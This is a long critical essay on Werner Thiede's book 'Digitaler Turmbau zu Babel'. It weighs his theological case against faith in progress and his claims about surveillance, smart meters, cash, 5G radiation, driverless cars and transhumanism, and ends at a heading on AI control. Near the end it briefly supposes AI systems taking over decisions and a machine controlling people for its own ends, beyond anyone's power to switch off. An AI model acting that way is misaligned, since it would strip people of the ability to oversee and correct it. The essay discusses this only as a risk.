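# Werner Thiede's "Digitaler Turmbau zu Babel": a theologian's case against faith in digital technology

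## What is the book, and what does the Tower of Babel stand for in it?

*Digitaler Turmbau zu Babel* ("The Digital Tower of Babel") is a German book about digitalisation, the move of work, administration, communication and private life onto networked computers. The Lutheran theologian Werner Thiede published it in Munich in 2015, and an enlarged second edition followed in 2021. The subtitle, *Der Technikwahn und seine Folgen*, means roughly "the technology delusion and its consequences". Thiede holds that modern societies look to digital technology to fulfil hopes that belong to religion, and that this is leading them into a trap.

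Thiede, born in 1955, is a retired pastor of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in Bavaria. Since 2007 he has also been an adjunct professor of systematic theology (the study of Christian doctrine as a connected whole) at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. His older books deal with the resurrection of the dead, the cosmic Christ and the problem of evil, and he has stayed interested in last things. His *Mythos Mobilfunk* (2012) covers the health risks and social effects of mobile telephony. For *Digitalisierungsrisiken und Fortschrittsglaube* (2019), he surveyed more than 60 books critical of digitalisation and concluded that the prevailing belief in progress was "frightfully naïve". So he knows this literature well, though he surveyed it as a critic of digitalisation himself.

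The second edition of Thiede's *Digitaler Turmbau zu Babel* runs to 272 pages. Thiede, a Lutheran pastor, closes it with 95 theses, deliberately matching the number Martin Luther wrote in 1517, which set off the Reformation. He had already made the religious charge before the book, in a 2014 article with 25 theses on a technological "substitute religion of tomorrow". BMZ Speyer, a church library, includes the article in its reading list *Digitalisierung* (2020).

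The clearest account of what the 2015 edition covers is a sympathetic review in the newsletter Strahlentelex from May 2015, in an issue headed *Elektrosensibilität braucht neue Forschung* ("electrosensitivity needs new research"). The reviewer describes a well-considered survey of addiction and digital learning, networked homes and cars, patient data, the commercialisation of research, mass surveillance, cybercrime, radiation and the silence of the churches. Thiede's own later references show that the first edition also discusses superintelligence (from page 94) and digital immortality (from page 146). Much of the book, then, is a catalogue of particular harms, which Thiede connects through the image of the tower.

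The idea of *Technikwahn* also unifies the book. *Wahn* is stronger than "error" and covers both delusion and mania. The Strahlentelex reviewer quotes Thiede on the "Massenwahn der Allvernetzung", the mass delusion of networking everything. In a guest lecture at a theological college in Giessen in February 2019, *Von der Fortschrittsambivalenz zur digitalen Fortschrittsfalle* ("From the ambivalence of progress to the digital progress trap"), Thiede argued that sensible people can fall into this state because enticing fantasies seduce them while they repress the reality of death. He drew on Sigmund Freud, who thought that the unconscious does not believe in its own death, and on Ernest Becker, who traced all culture to the effort to master the fear of dying. In Thiede's account, people who control more and more of the world cannot bear that they still have to die, so they stop seeing the limits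 of what they build.

Thiede may be right about why people trust digital technology, but that doesn't show the trust is mistaken. Calling it a delusion also means that disagreement starts to count as a symptom. The Strahlentelex reviewer takes this to the extreme, remarking that "digital dementia" keeps people from noticing what is happening to them, a claim nobody could answer. Thiede needs a separate argument that the trust is mistaken, and he has one.

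### The story and its parts

In Genesis 11:1–9, all people speak one language. They settle on a plain in Babylonia, fire bricks, and decide to build a city and a tower with its top in the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered over the earth. God comes down to look and observes that they are one people with one language, that this is only the beginning, and that nothing they plan will now be beyond them. So he confuses their language and scatters them, and they stop building the city. The narrator ends with a pun linking the name Babel to *balal*, a Hebrew verb for mixing or confusing.

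Thiede himself draws two of the possible parallels plainly, the height and the failure. In the 2019 lecture the comparison takes up one sentence: as at Babel, Thiede says, a "great failure" threatens digitalisation, whose ambition he calls titanic. He had just quoted Angela Merkel, then chancellor, wondering whether she would still be the same human being with a chip in her brain, and had added that progress turns into a trap by climbing to dizzying heights. The usual moral of the tower, that people want to be gods, also runs through his work of those years. In a radio talk of July 2015, *Digitale Revolution und Kirche*, he warned that digital technology tempts people into a kind of self-worship, and he called on the churches to oppose the idolising of the digital. (He is not tied to one image for this. By 2023 artificial intelligence had become a golden calf.)

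Thiede gives readers little help in matching the other parts of the story to digital technology. The single language could stand for digital code, which puts a song, a bank balance and a medical record into the same form. Thiede comes closest to this when he draws on Nietzsche to complain that computing reduces everything to what a machine can count at lightning speed. The builders' wish to make a name for themselves fits the slogan of the German politician Dorothee Bär, whom he quotes as wanting Germany to become "digital world champion". It also fits the selfie, which he treats as a still harmless case of narcissism. The scattering of the people could correspond to a passage in his essay *Im Namen des Fortschritts* (2023), which says that people whose faith in progress has collapsed take up conspiracy myths, and that these myths split society. The Strahlentelex reviewer adds drones as the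 tip of the tower, since the same machine can deliver a parcel, spy on a neighbour and drop a bomb.

### From an attribute of God to a trap

The 2019 lecture gives the fullest version of the argument behind the image, beginning with a contrast between biblical and modern views of history. Thiede says that history in the Bible has ups and downs rather than a straight line of progress. The ups are owed to God, and earthly history ends in a catastrophe from which only God can bring anything new. In the modern age, he argues, people took over the hope for God's kingdom and turned it into something they could bring about themselves. His example is the inventor and industrialist Werner von Siemens, who told an audience in 1886 that research and invention would make humanity better, happier and more content with its lot.

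Thiede traces the idea of a *progressus in infinitum*, an advance without end, to the Enlightenment, and names Hobbes, Leibniz and Christian Wolff as thinkers who placed the highest good in moving on to ever further goals. He then cites the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, for whom modern science and technology transfer infinity, "ein Prädikat Gottes" (an attribute of God), to the world. Once people treat the world, or what they can do with it, as limitless, they can be promised anything from technology, including the defeat of death.

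Thiede calls the modern idea of progress a *Rechenfehler*, a mistake in calculation, because it assumes that technical development will rise forever and leaves out the fact that everything in the world, and the world itself, will end. In the 2015 radio talk he said that if even the galaxies perish, no digital technology can save the soul. In the 2023 essay he writes that believers in progress treat it like the series of numbers, which has no last number. He concludes that the great promises of the digital revolution are hollow.

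Besides arguing that nobody can keep these promises, Thiede claims that we are in a "progress trap" (*Fortschrittsfalle*). This goes further than the common view that progress brings both good and harm. The publisher, oekom, still uses the word "Ambivalenzen" to describe the 2021 edition, but in the lecture Thiede says that the bad side of progress has gained a momentum of its own, supplied by progress itself, so that the whole enterprise is increasingly dangerous to the earth, humanity and individuals. He places the tipping point where technology stops relieving practical hardship and starts providing luxuries such as the smart home. His three examples are surveillance, 5G mobile networks and the military use of artificial intelligence.

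Thiede has a theological predecessor for this view in Hanns Lilje, a Lutheran bishop who wrote in 1956 that technology has demonic possibilities, by which he meant that an originally good purpose can turn into its opposite. Thiede also makes a pun on *Fortschritt*, the German word for progress. Hyphenated as *Fort-schritt*, it means a step away, which he uses to mean a step away from the basic values of a culture once shaped by Christianity.

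### Does finitude do the work?

Thiede's argument is partly sound. It works, without any theology, against anyone who promises literally endless ascent or a machine that will keep a mind running for ever. It is much less clear that many people hold such a view. Officials who want electricity meters read by radio, for example, are not pursuing endless progress. Thiede would answer that they rely on the assumption whether or not they notice it, but his history of the assumption is thin. He cites a German Wikipedia article for the philosophers of endless progress. Kant, whom he also brings in, was writing about the endless moral improvement of the will, not about technical progress such as faster networks.

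The larger difficulty is one of scale. The fact that a climb must end somewhere doesn't show that the next step is a bad one. A hearing aid still works in a universe that will one day go dark. If finitude made technology pointless or harmful, it would do the same to hospitals and church organs, and Thiede plainly does not think that. He also mentions nearer limits that might bear on the next step, such as shrinking forests, vanishing insects, plastic in the seas and a changing climate. People can measure these, and the measurements could show that a particular technology does too much harm. But that has to be shown case by case, and the death of the galaxies adds nothing to the evidence.

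Thiede anticipates this sort of objection. In the 2023 essay he concedes that people have often corrected the wrong turns of progress, and he gives two replies. The first is that they have not always managed it, as the state of the environment shows. This is true, but a record of some failures and some repairs is just the ambivalence he says we have left behind. His second, better reply is that technology has become so powerful and complex that a wrong turn can do fatal damage, while there is less and less room and time to reverse it.

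That version of the trap does not depend on infinity, and writers with no interest in theology have worried about something similar. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is young and easy to change, and that by the time the harms are plain, the technology is so built into everything that changing it is slow and expensive. If Thiede is right about the trap, this is probably why. The evidence is mixed, however. In the lecture, Thiede states as the basic law of endless progress that whatever can be made gets made. Two cases show that this is not a law: governments agreed in 1987 to cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though they were useful, profitable and already everywhere, and Germany switched off its last nuclear reactors in April 2023. Neither case proves that a country could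 back out of networked payments or hospitals, which may well be harder.

The tipping point is the weakest part. Need and luxury are hard to separate, since a sensor that is a toy in one flat may call an ambulance in another. The test also doesn't fit Thiede's own examples of state surveillance and autonomous weapons, which governments pursue because they believe they need them.

Another of Thiede's arguments does not depend on any of this, so even a reader who thinks the universe will last for ever could accept it. Industry often asks whether the opportunities of digitalisation outweigh the risks. In the 2019 lecture, Thiede rejects the question, arguing that some of the risks are losses of fundamental rights, which nobody may trade for convenience or growth. He had already doubted in the 2015 radio talk that opportunities and risks can be weighed against each other at all. He still has to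 show that a given system violates a right, and most of his case depends on this.

For a believer, if infinity belongs to God, then treating the world as infinite is also idolatry, whatever the consequences. Thiede ends this part of the lecture with the verb *rechnen*, which can mean "to calculate" or "to reckon with". He suggests that the modern faith in progress may have miscalculated because it does not reckon with God's last judgement, a claim that evidence about networks could neither support nor undermine.

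### Other readings of Babel

The Tower of Babel is an imperfect image for Thiede's argument. In his account, the digital tower must fail because the world is finite and the builders have miscalculated. In Genesis, the builders have made no such mistake and would have succeeded. God steps in because, he says, nothing they plan will now be beyond them. If anything, the story better suits people who fear that technology will work than people who think its promises are hollow. Thiede takes both positions at different times.

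Scholars also disagree about whether the story is about pride. Christoph Uehlinger, in *Weltreich und "eine Rede"* (1990), connected it with the Assyrian empire, whose kings boasted of bringing subject peoples to "one speech", and with King Sargon II's new capital, left unfinished at his death. On that reading, the story criticizes a ruler who forces many peoples into a single project. Theodore Hiebert, in *The Tower of Babel and the Origin of the World's Cultures* (2007), argued that the story explains why there are many cultures. In his reading, the builders want to stay together and stay the same, and God gives the world its variety, but not as a punishment. The text offers him some support. It has no word for pride, the builders say they fear being scattered, and a top "in the heavens" may only mean that the tower is very tall, since Deuteronomy describes city walls in the same terms.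 Defenders of the older view can point to the builders' wish to make a name for themselves. One chapter later God promises to make Abraham's name great, suggesting that a great name is for God to give.

These readings do not refute Thiede, since a preacher may use a biblical image without settling its interpretation, but they would shift the emphasis of his book. If Babel is a story about empire, it fits his pages on surveillance and the power of a few corporations better than it fits the theory of endless progress. Hiebert's reading is more awkward for Thiede because it would make the "great failure" good news. A single worldwide system would collapse, leaving room for many ways of living.

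Other Christian writers also use the Tower of Babel. According to the bookseller's description, Mark T. Mitchell's *Breaking Babel* presents the tower as rebuilt in a web of silicon and electricity that concentrates power as never before, a view close to Thiede's. The American journalist Tony Reinke, in *Eine biblische und praktische Theologie der Technik* (2025), the German translation of a 2022 book, instead defines technology as amplified human strength, which includes both the tower and Noah's ark. The people of Babel built the tower because they could not reach heaven, and God designed the ark because Noah could not swim through the flood. Reinke also objects to interpreters who read David's victory over Goliath as a lesson against technology, because David had a well-engineered sling as well as faith. He quotes at length from Augustine's praise of human inventions, including sauces.

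Reinke holds that a skill or tool can serve a neighbour or harm one, and that the user chooses which. Thiede disagrees. In the lecture, he cites with approval Lilje's view that technology is not neutral, because technical processes by their nature directly affect how people live together.

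## What harms does Thiede expect from data collection, networks and automation?

Thiede bases his warnings about particular technologies on his refusal to trade fundamental rights for convenience or growth. He calls such a trade *verrechnen*, a bookkeeping term for setting a credit against a debt. In describing Thiede's 2021 edition, the publisher also uses the verb for politicians, firms and consumers who think they can offset the risks or talk them down. In the 2019 lecture, Thiede quotes an election slogan of the liberal FDP, "Digitalisierung first, Bedenken second" (digitalisation first, misgivings second), and calls the attitude behind it morally reprehensible.

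An obvious objection is that rights conflict and courts routinely weigh them. German judges ask whether a measure that restricts a right serves a legitimate aim, whether it helps, whether something milder would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the gain. Without that last question, a health office could not quarantine anyone and a tax office could not ask what people earn. Thiede also weighs benefits against risks. He said in an interview with Rath-Sangkhakorn in *Tolle Welt oder Horrorwelt?* (2019) that the benefit of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, is out of all proportion to the health risk, though he conceded that the benefit is easier to see in factories than in private homes.

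Thiede's best reply is to let judges balance ordinary interferences but insist that some surveillance violates human dignity, which no public interest can outweigh. Dignity is the subject of the last part of his lecture. Article 1 of the German constitution declares it inviolable, and German courts refuse to weigh it against other interests. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that police may not bug conversations at the core of private life, however serious the crime. In 2006 it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not use innocent passengers as a means of saving others.

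He worries that even this protection is weakening. He complains that a leading legal commentary of 2003 no longer presented Article 1 as a moral value that comes before all law, and he takes this as proof that dignity rests on a belief people can give up. For Thiede, that belief is that God made humans in his image, though a secular reader can accept the legal rule without it. But the narrower premise covers far fewer cases. A radio water meter is very different from a hijacked airliner, and judging most of the technologies he attacks requires assessing how much harm they do.

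### A net that catches its users

Thiede says in the lecture that the wonderful possibility of networking turns into a *Fangnetz*, a net for catching things. The connection that brings people a service also sends back data about them, and they cannot see what is sent. Thiede thinks companies and intelligence services take this data at the very limit of what the law allows. He cites Glenn Greenwald's book on the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the American intelligence services, and a February 2019 report that 17,000 Android apps tracked their users without permission.

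In the 2015 radio talk, Thiede argued that people who say they have nothing to hide misjudge their own need for privacy, because knowing that someone may always be watching makes people anxious and inwardly unfree. He quoted a paper by his own regional church, which describes a "holy district" in every person, open only to God. The Constitutional Court had reached a similar view without theology in its 1983 ruling on the census. It said that people who don't know who is recording their behaviour will try not to stand out, and may stay away from a protest they have a right to join. Some evidence supports this. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Snowden's leaks.

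Thiede's extreme case is China, which he says is preparing a kind of Schufa (Germany's main credit bureau) for every situation in life, with citizens watching and morally educating one another. He thinks Europeans who call this unthinkable at home underestimate both China's ambitions and the rule that whatever can be made gets made. The Chinese system is real but patchier than he suggests. It has no single national score for each citizen, and much of it consists of company ratings and official blacklists. The blacklists can still hurt people who ignore a court order to pay a debt, for instance by preventing them from buying plane tickets.

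Europe has so far restricted such scoring. An EU ban on social scoring took effect in February 2025. The European Court of Justice had already ruled in December 2023 that when lenders draw heavily on Schufa's score, Schufa itself is making an automated decision, which EU law generally forbids. Thiede rightly complains that the Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights, a text by private citizens, is not binding. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has bound companies since May 2018, with fines of up to four percent of worldwide turnover, though getting companies to obey it is the harder problem.

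### Meters, cars and cash

Thiede's second worry is that people can't decline data collection. His favourite example is the smart meter, an electricity meter that records when a household uses power and sends the record out. The Deutsche Bundesstiftung Umwelt, an environmental foundation, notes that a law in force since September 2016 brought compulsory smart meters into private homes. According to the Virtuelles Datenschutzbüro's *Smart Meter*, an online guide to data protection, the readings can reveal which appliances a household runs and when, though in principle suppliers may use them only for billing. A Bundestag paper warns about the misuse of readings taken every two seconds, and adds that smart meters can interfere with several fundamental rights, including the inviolability of the home. In Austria's parliament, however, one speaker said that the surveillance worth worrying about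 was state spyware and the scanning of private chats, not smart meters.

Thiede and seven other professors signed an appeal against compulsory radio meters, which appears in Elektrosmog-Report's *Kein Zwang zur Datenfreigabe* (2017). They ask the authorities to respect people's fears about their own homes whatever the current state of the science. This framing is sensible because a person can have a right to refuse something harmless. They also want the law to guarantee a wired alternative. Here Thiede uses the test he seems to reject, since he is asking whether something milder would work as well, and a cable often would. In a YouGov poll of 2,019 people, reported in Wohnungswirtschaft heute's *Zwangseinbau intelligenter Stromzähler* (2015), 60 percent also opposed compulsory installation, though an energy company paid for the poll.

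By 2023 Thiede was writing that the authorities were forcing mobile radiation into almost every household to read meters. This was an overstatement for electricity. According to diagnose:funk (2023), a group that campaigns against mobile radiation, a meter with a communication module is compulsory only for households that use more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year, about twice the German average, or that have a heat pump or a car charging point. Other households need only a digital meter without the module, but the law lets meter operators install the module there too, and customers have no right to refuse it. Thiede's claim was more accurate for heating, because German landlords have until the end of 2026 to replace most older devices with ones that can be read remotely.

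He also predicted that every car would eventually have to be connected to a network. Since 2018, new car models in the EU have had to carry an automatic emergency caller with its own mobile connection, and manufacturers have added much more connectivity. The Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren, an ethics commission that the German transport minister set up in 2016, held that owners and users should decide what happens to their vehicles' data, according to a Bundestag summary. Practice has fallen short of that, and Thiede's net fairly describes two cases. In December 2024 the Chaos Computer Club, an association of German hackers, showed that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars poorly protected online, including many cars' locations. A month later the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of recording drivers' locations as often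 as every three seconds and selling the data without proper consent.

Cash matters to Thiede because paying with it leaves no record, needs no company's permission and works in a power cut. He says people are working to abolish it. Noack and Philipper trace this fear to the European Central Bank's decision to stop issuing the 500-euro note and to discussion of a legal limit on cash payments. Critics took these for the first step towards abolition, while the officials said they were fighting crime. The president of the Bundesbank, Weidmann (2018), said in *Eröffnungsrede* that cash still had its place and would stay in heavy use. At the time, Germans used it for about three in four purchases. By 2023 the share had fallen to about half, mostly because customers like cards and phones. Nearly half of Germans and Austrians do not want to give cash up, according to the NZZ (2024).

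A conspiracy against cash is therefore hard to find, but cash could disappear without one if too few customers use it and shops and bank branches stop handling it. EU governments seem to have noticed this risk, and in December 2025 they agreed on a negotiating position that would stop most shops from refusing cash. A few months earlier, economists at the European Central Bank had argued in *Keep calm and carry cash* (2025) that people need cash most in a crisis. One of their examples was the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, when many card terminals stopped working.

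The same dependence gives attackers more targets. In the 2023 essay Thiede quotes Germany's cybersecurity agency, which expected the high threat level to persist or worsen, and he calls it blind to keep putting sensitive infrastructure online regardless. The prediction has held up. In September 2025 criminals attacked a single supplier of check-in software, and staff at airports in Berlin, Brussels and London had to process passengers by hand. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. According to CyberScoop's account that month, the centre found the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and thought ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. That counts against the view that we are already trapped, though it offers little reassurance to a small hospital that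 has never had such security.

### Work and driving

Thiede says little about jobs. In the lecture he remarks that more and more people worry that "Industry 4.0", the German name for networked factories, will cause unemployment. He cites a study of EU opinion polls that found Europeans had become less favourable towards robots since 2012. The study shows only that people are worried, and by his own account they were already worried in 1886, when Werner von Siemens had to answer critics who feared that machines would leave workers with less work and less freedom. Machines have destroyed many jobs since then, but people have mostly found others.

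This time may be different, and there are early signs in call centre work. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that the number of call centre workers worldwide had fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak, after more than ten years of growth. The decline started in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, but the timing alone doesn't show that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call centre workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Contact centre and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to a count by their own association that The Straits Times reported in November 2026. None of this is mass unemployment, but the move to worse-paid jobs is closer to what Siemens's critics feared when they spoke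 of workers becoming more dependent.

Thiede considers self-driving cars a luxury. He told Rath-Sangkhakorn that they hardly relieve any real hardship and that many people are horrified by the idea of no longer steering their own car. In 2016 he published an essay whose title asked whether autonomous cars were coming without any assessment of their consequences. The ethics commission on driving first met that September, and its members included experts in such assessments. It concluded that the state should license automated cars only if they can be expected to do less harm than human drivers, and it forbade programmers to offset (*verrechnen*) one victim against another in an unavoidable crash. The commission thus combined a balance of risks with a ban on offsetting victims, which suggests that Thiede did not have to choose between them.

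Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is even roughly right, "luxury" is the wrong word for driverless cars, because they prevent serious injuries.

But driverless cars also fail in ways that human drivers don't. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. In December 2025 its cars had stalled at dead traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco. Unlike one driver's mistake, a fault in shared software can appear in every car at once, which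 supports Thiede's worry about dependence. But the freeway ban suggests that a government can still take a technology off the road when it wants to.

### Mobile radiation

Thiede's claims about radiation from mobile networks are in a different position, because they are claims about biology. When Kern, in *5G expansion*, asked how his approach differed from that of doctors and engineers, Thiede said that he argues mainly as a systematic theologian and takes up the medical arguments as well. (Kern sat on the board of diagnose:funk and had signed the appeal on meters with him, so he wasn't likely to press the point.)

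In *Mythos Mobilfunk* (2012), Thiede relied on the World Health Organization's warning that mobile phones are "possibly carcinogenic". The WHO's cancer agency uses that label when it has some evidence of a link but cannot rule out chance or bias. Thiede went further in a November 2016 article, as paraphrased in Elektrosmog-Report's *Kurzmeldungen* (2017). He treated a higher risk of brain tumours as a fact and electrosensitivity, in which people trace their ill health to electromagnetic fields, as a genuine disease. In the 2019 lecture he quoted the physician Karl Hecht, who expected 5G to warm the earth's atmosphere and gently grill everything living on it.

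The WHO has since commissioned a series of reviews. Ken Karipidis and colleagues published the main one on human cancer in 2024, using 63 articles with participants from 22 countries. They estimated that regular mobile phone users had 1.01 times other people's risk of glioma, a common malignant brain tumour. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 1.13, which is consistent with no effect or a small one in either direction. They found no rise in risk among people who had used phones for longer, and they rated the evidence as moderately certain. A companion review of other cancers, in 2025, was also broadly reassuring, but on weaker evidence.

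A 2025 review for the WHO supports Thiede's concern. Meike Mevissen and colleagues examined 52 animal studies and concluded with high certainty that the radiation causes gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. It is hard to know what this means for people. In the largest of these experiments, by the US National Toxicology Program, the rats absorbed up to 6 watts per kilogram over their whole bodies, 75 times the limit for the public, for nine hours a day. The finding is a good reason for more research, but it doesn't establish a risk to people.

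The claim about electrosensitivity has weaker support. In 2024, Xavier Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues reviewed for the WHO about 40 experiments in which researchers exposed volunteers to real or sham fields. The volunteers could not tell real from sham any better than chance, and those who called themselves electrosensitive did no better than the rest. Their symptoms are real, and Thiede is right that officials should treat these people decently, but the fields don't seem to cause the symptoms.

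Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection says there is no scientifically established harm below the legal limits. It ran 54 research projects from 2002 to 2008, at a cost of 17 million euros, and saw no reason to change those limits, though it left open the effects on children and of phone use over more than ten years. It still advises people to use a headset and avoid long calls where reception is poor.

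Thiede wrongly reasons that a hundred times more data over 5G may mean a hundred times more radiation. In the 1990s a digital phone sent about 10 kilobits a second at an average power of up to a quarter of a watt. A 4G phone sends thousands of times as much data at up to about a fifth of a watt. 5G was also not an entirely new kind of radiation when it arrived. FIR (2019), a research institute in Aachen, explained that it would at first share the frequencies that older networks already used. Total exposure may well rise as transmitters multiply, and Thiede can quote the German government saying so, but it starts from a very low level. Lennart Hardell, a Swedish oncologist who believes that phones cause brain tumours, measured about 0.025 watts per square metre on a busy square in Stockholm. Midday sun delivers roughly 40,000 times that, so radiation at this level is too weak to cook anyone.

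The household devices are weaker still. According to the brochure *Deutschland spricht über 5G*, a radio smoke alarm transmits for a few hundredths of a second each hour. The engineer Dietrich Moldan, whose measurements Elektrosmog-Report also covered, found that one brand sends a signal about every two minutes, day and night, with readings of up to 500 microwatts per square metre. He objects to comparing this with the German limits, which cover only large fixed transmitters. He may be right about the law, but the body absorbs the same energy from a signal whichever device sends it, and the international guideline for these frequencies is more than 8,000 times higher than his top reading.

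Thiede's remaining argument rests on the precautionary principle, the rule that authorities may act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. In the 2012 book he notes that the European Environment Agency named mobile telephony in 2001 as a problem area for the new century, alongside climate change and genetically modified organisms. The agency had studied how governments ignored early warnings about asbestos and other hazards, and he is right that such warnings deserve attention. But he also complains that nobody has proved 5G harmless, and no study could prove that of any technology. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 ask officials who invoke the principle to keep measures proportionate and to examine the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of doing nothing. Precaution therefore requires the weighing that Thiede rejects. Using a headset or a wired heating meter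 is easy to justify on these terms, but a halt to 5G would need much better evidence than he has.

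## What does Thiede say about artificial intelligence and the wish to outgrow the human?

Thiede discusses the hope of digital immortality in the 2015 edition of *Digitaler Turmbau zu Babel* and sets out his objections to it in the 2019 lecture. Some people hope to record a human mind, keep it running on a computer after the body dies, and perhaps bring it back as an avatar, a digital figure that looks and talks like the dead person. The "prophets of Silicon Valley", as Thiede calls them, expected this within about 25 years, at least for customers who could afford it. He wonders whether the mass move into virtual worlds is fundamentally an escape from a reality in which bodies die.

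Nobody seems close to uploading a human mind. In October 2024 scientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. But Thiede's objections don't depend on the state of neuroscience, because he tries to show that even a working upload would not deliver what its advocates promise.

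### Living on as data

He argues that the upload would only be a replica of the person, and credits the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem with showing this. If a clinic scanned a woman's brain and started the program while she was still in the waiting room, the program would output the claim that it was her. It plainly wouldn't be, and it is hard to see how her death an hour later could turn it into her.

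In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that such a copy might not strictly be the same person, but he thought this mattered much less than people suppose. In his view, we have reason to care that our memories, plans and character carry on, and a good copy would preserve them. Thiede does not discuss this reply. His own position raises a similar problem, since Christians who hope for resurrection need to explain why the risen person is not a copy. Many twentieth-century Protestant theologians taught that the whole person dies and that God then makes that person anew. The philosopher of religion John Hick, who believed in resurrection, called the result a "replica". Thiede can avoid this problem because in the 2023 essay he speaks of an immortal soul, which could carry a person's identity from one life to the next. But his objection to the upload is then that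 it lacks a soul, and anyone who doubts that souls exist can still give Parfit's reply.

Thiede's other objection is that, because the world is finite, an upload would perish with the universe, so uploading could only postpone death. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that life in an ever-expanding universe might avoid this end by thinking more and more slowly, so that it never ran out of energy. Frank Tipler, another physicist, whom Thiede mentions only as a symptom of the flight from death, argued that computers in a collapsing universe could raise the dead and complete infinitely many thoughts before the end. In 1998 astronomers found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which counts against both ideas, so Thiede is probably right about the physics. But few people would refuse an extra ten thousand years of life just because it would eventually end.

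Thiede is more convincing when he says that Christians mean something else by eternal life. In the lecture he describes it as God calling his creatures to share in his own eternity, which no server could provide, however long it ran. An upload is therefore a poor substitute for heaven, but it could still appeal to someone who does not expect heaven.

### A substitute religion

Thiede calls faith in digital technology an *Ersatzreligion*, a secular belief that takes over the promises of religion, mainly because it promises to defeat death. Another reason is that, in his view, believers in progress treat pessimists as heretics. He quotes the philosopher Georg Picht, who said in 1969 that most scientists react to any doubt about making whatever can be made as religious believers react to blasphemy. He also thinks that people have moved their basic trust in life from God to technology. His evidence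 includes a statement by the EKD, the federation of Germany's Protestant churches, about trusting in God's company "also in the digital society". The example is weak, since the EKD was still placing its trust in God.

The label exactly fits people like the American engineer Anthony Levandowski, who in 2015 founded a church to worship a godhead based on artificial intelligence. It is a poor description of someone who files a tax return online. Even where the label fits, it doesn't show that the belief is false, and a theologian in particular should accept that.

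Others have made the comparison since. In the interview *KI*, the philosopher Claudia Paganini (2026) argues that AI is becoming a new deity and that people are falling into a nearly self-chosen immaturity. She has received death threats for this thesis.

By 2023 Thiede was treating digital immortality as part of transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. He explains the movement with a word Hegel liked, *aufheben*, which can mean to preserve, to raise or to cancel. Transhumanists preserve something human, he says, because they see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment and want people to be healthier and happier. They also want to raise humans to a higher state. Thiede fears they will end up cancelling the human, since people must leave behind whatever they rise above.

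The philosopher Armin Grunwald, whom Thiede quotes, distinguishes two waves of writers in an article for the Katholische Akademie in Bayern. The first expects technology to mend people's physical, mental and moral defects step by step, while the more recent one expects machines to replace people altogether. A hearing implant belongs with the first and threatens nobody. Thiede would need to show why mending people leads to replacing them, and he can't do that with Hegel's wordplay.

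Thiede has a better argument when he asks who would enjoy the freedom that transhumanists promise. If the improvements change someone enough, the result may no longer be the same person. But growing up also changes people a great deal, and we still consider the adult the same person as the child. Much would depend on how gradual the change was and who controlled it.

Thiede adds that wanting a better human insults the dignity of today's imperfect humans. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher sympathetic to transhumanism, answered this kind of charge in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) by arguing that humans and enhanced humans could both have dignity. Wanting to improve someone also doesn't require thinking less of them, as when parents buy glasses for a short-sighted child.

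Thiede does not want people to stay as they are for ever, either. He points out that Christian theology hopes for *Vergottung*, deification, in which God perfects human beings as a gift and they remain human. He objects to people trying to do this for themselves, and calls transhumanism a half-baked fiction of unbelief and impatience. The Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, has a section with a similar thought in its heading, where grace is the true "more than human". (Dante had already made up a verb, *trasumanar*, for his own ascent into paradise.)

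### Automatonomie

Thiede's best-known word for the danger of AI itself is *Automatonomie*, which he coined in the 2023 essay from "automaton" and "autonomy". He grants that AI is enormously capable and has brought real advances in medicine and administration. People will therefore inevitably trust it with more decisions and give it more power, he says. It reaches those decisions by deep learning, and nobody can see how. People lose autonomy as the machines become more autonomous. Thiede expects this to begin with ever more perfect surveillance, continue with algorithms that steer people through half-hidden nudges, and end with submission to a whole system of AI rule.

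Some evidence supports the step from trust to dependence. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after experienced doctors at four Polish centres started using AI to spot growths in the bowel, they found growths in 22 percent of patients when working without it, down from 28 percent before it was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed too, but it suggests that people can lose a skill within months of delegating it.

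Thiede is wrong to say that people "logically" lose whatever autonomy machines gain, because a machine can gain autonomy without taking it from anyone. A blind woman whose phone reads her letters aloud gains autonomy, since she no longer has to ask a neighbour. People lose autonomy when they can't take a decision back, or no longer know enough to tell whether the machine got it right. This test is more useful than Thiede's because it distinguishes the Polish doctors from the blind woman.

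The last stage of the argument also treats two different dangers as one. The first is that companies and governments use machines to control people, and most of the surveillance and nudging Thiede describes is of this kind. The second is that a machine would control people for its own ends. Voters and courts can act against the first danger, but they would be little help against a system that nobody could switch off.

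### Who will make it obey?

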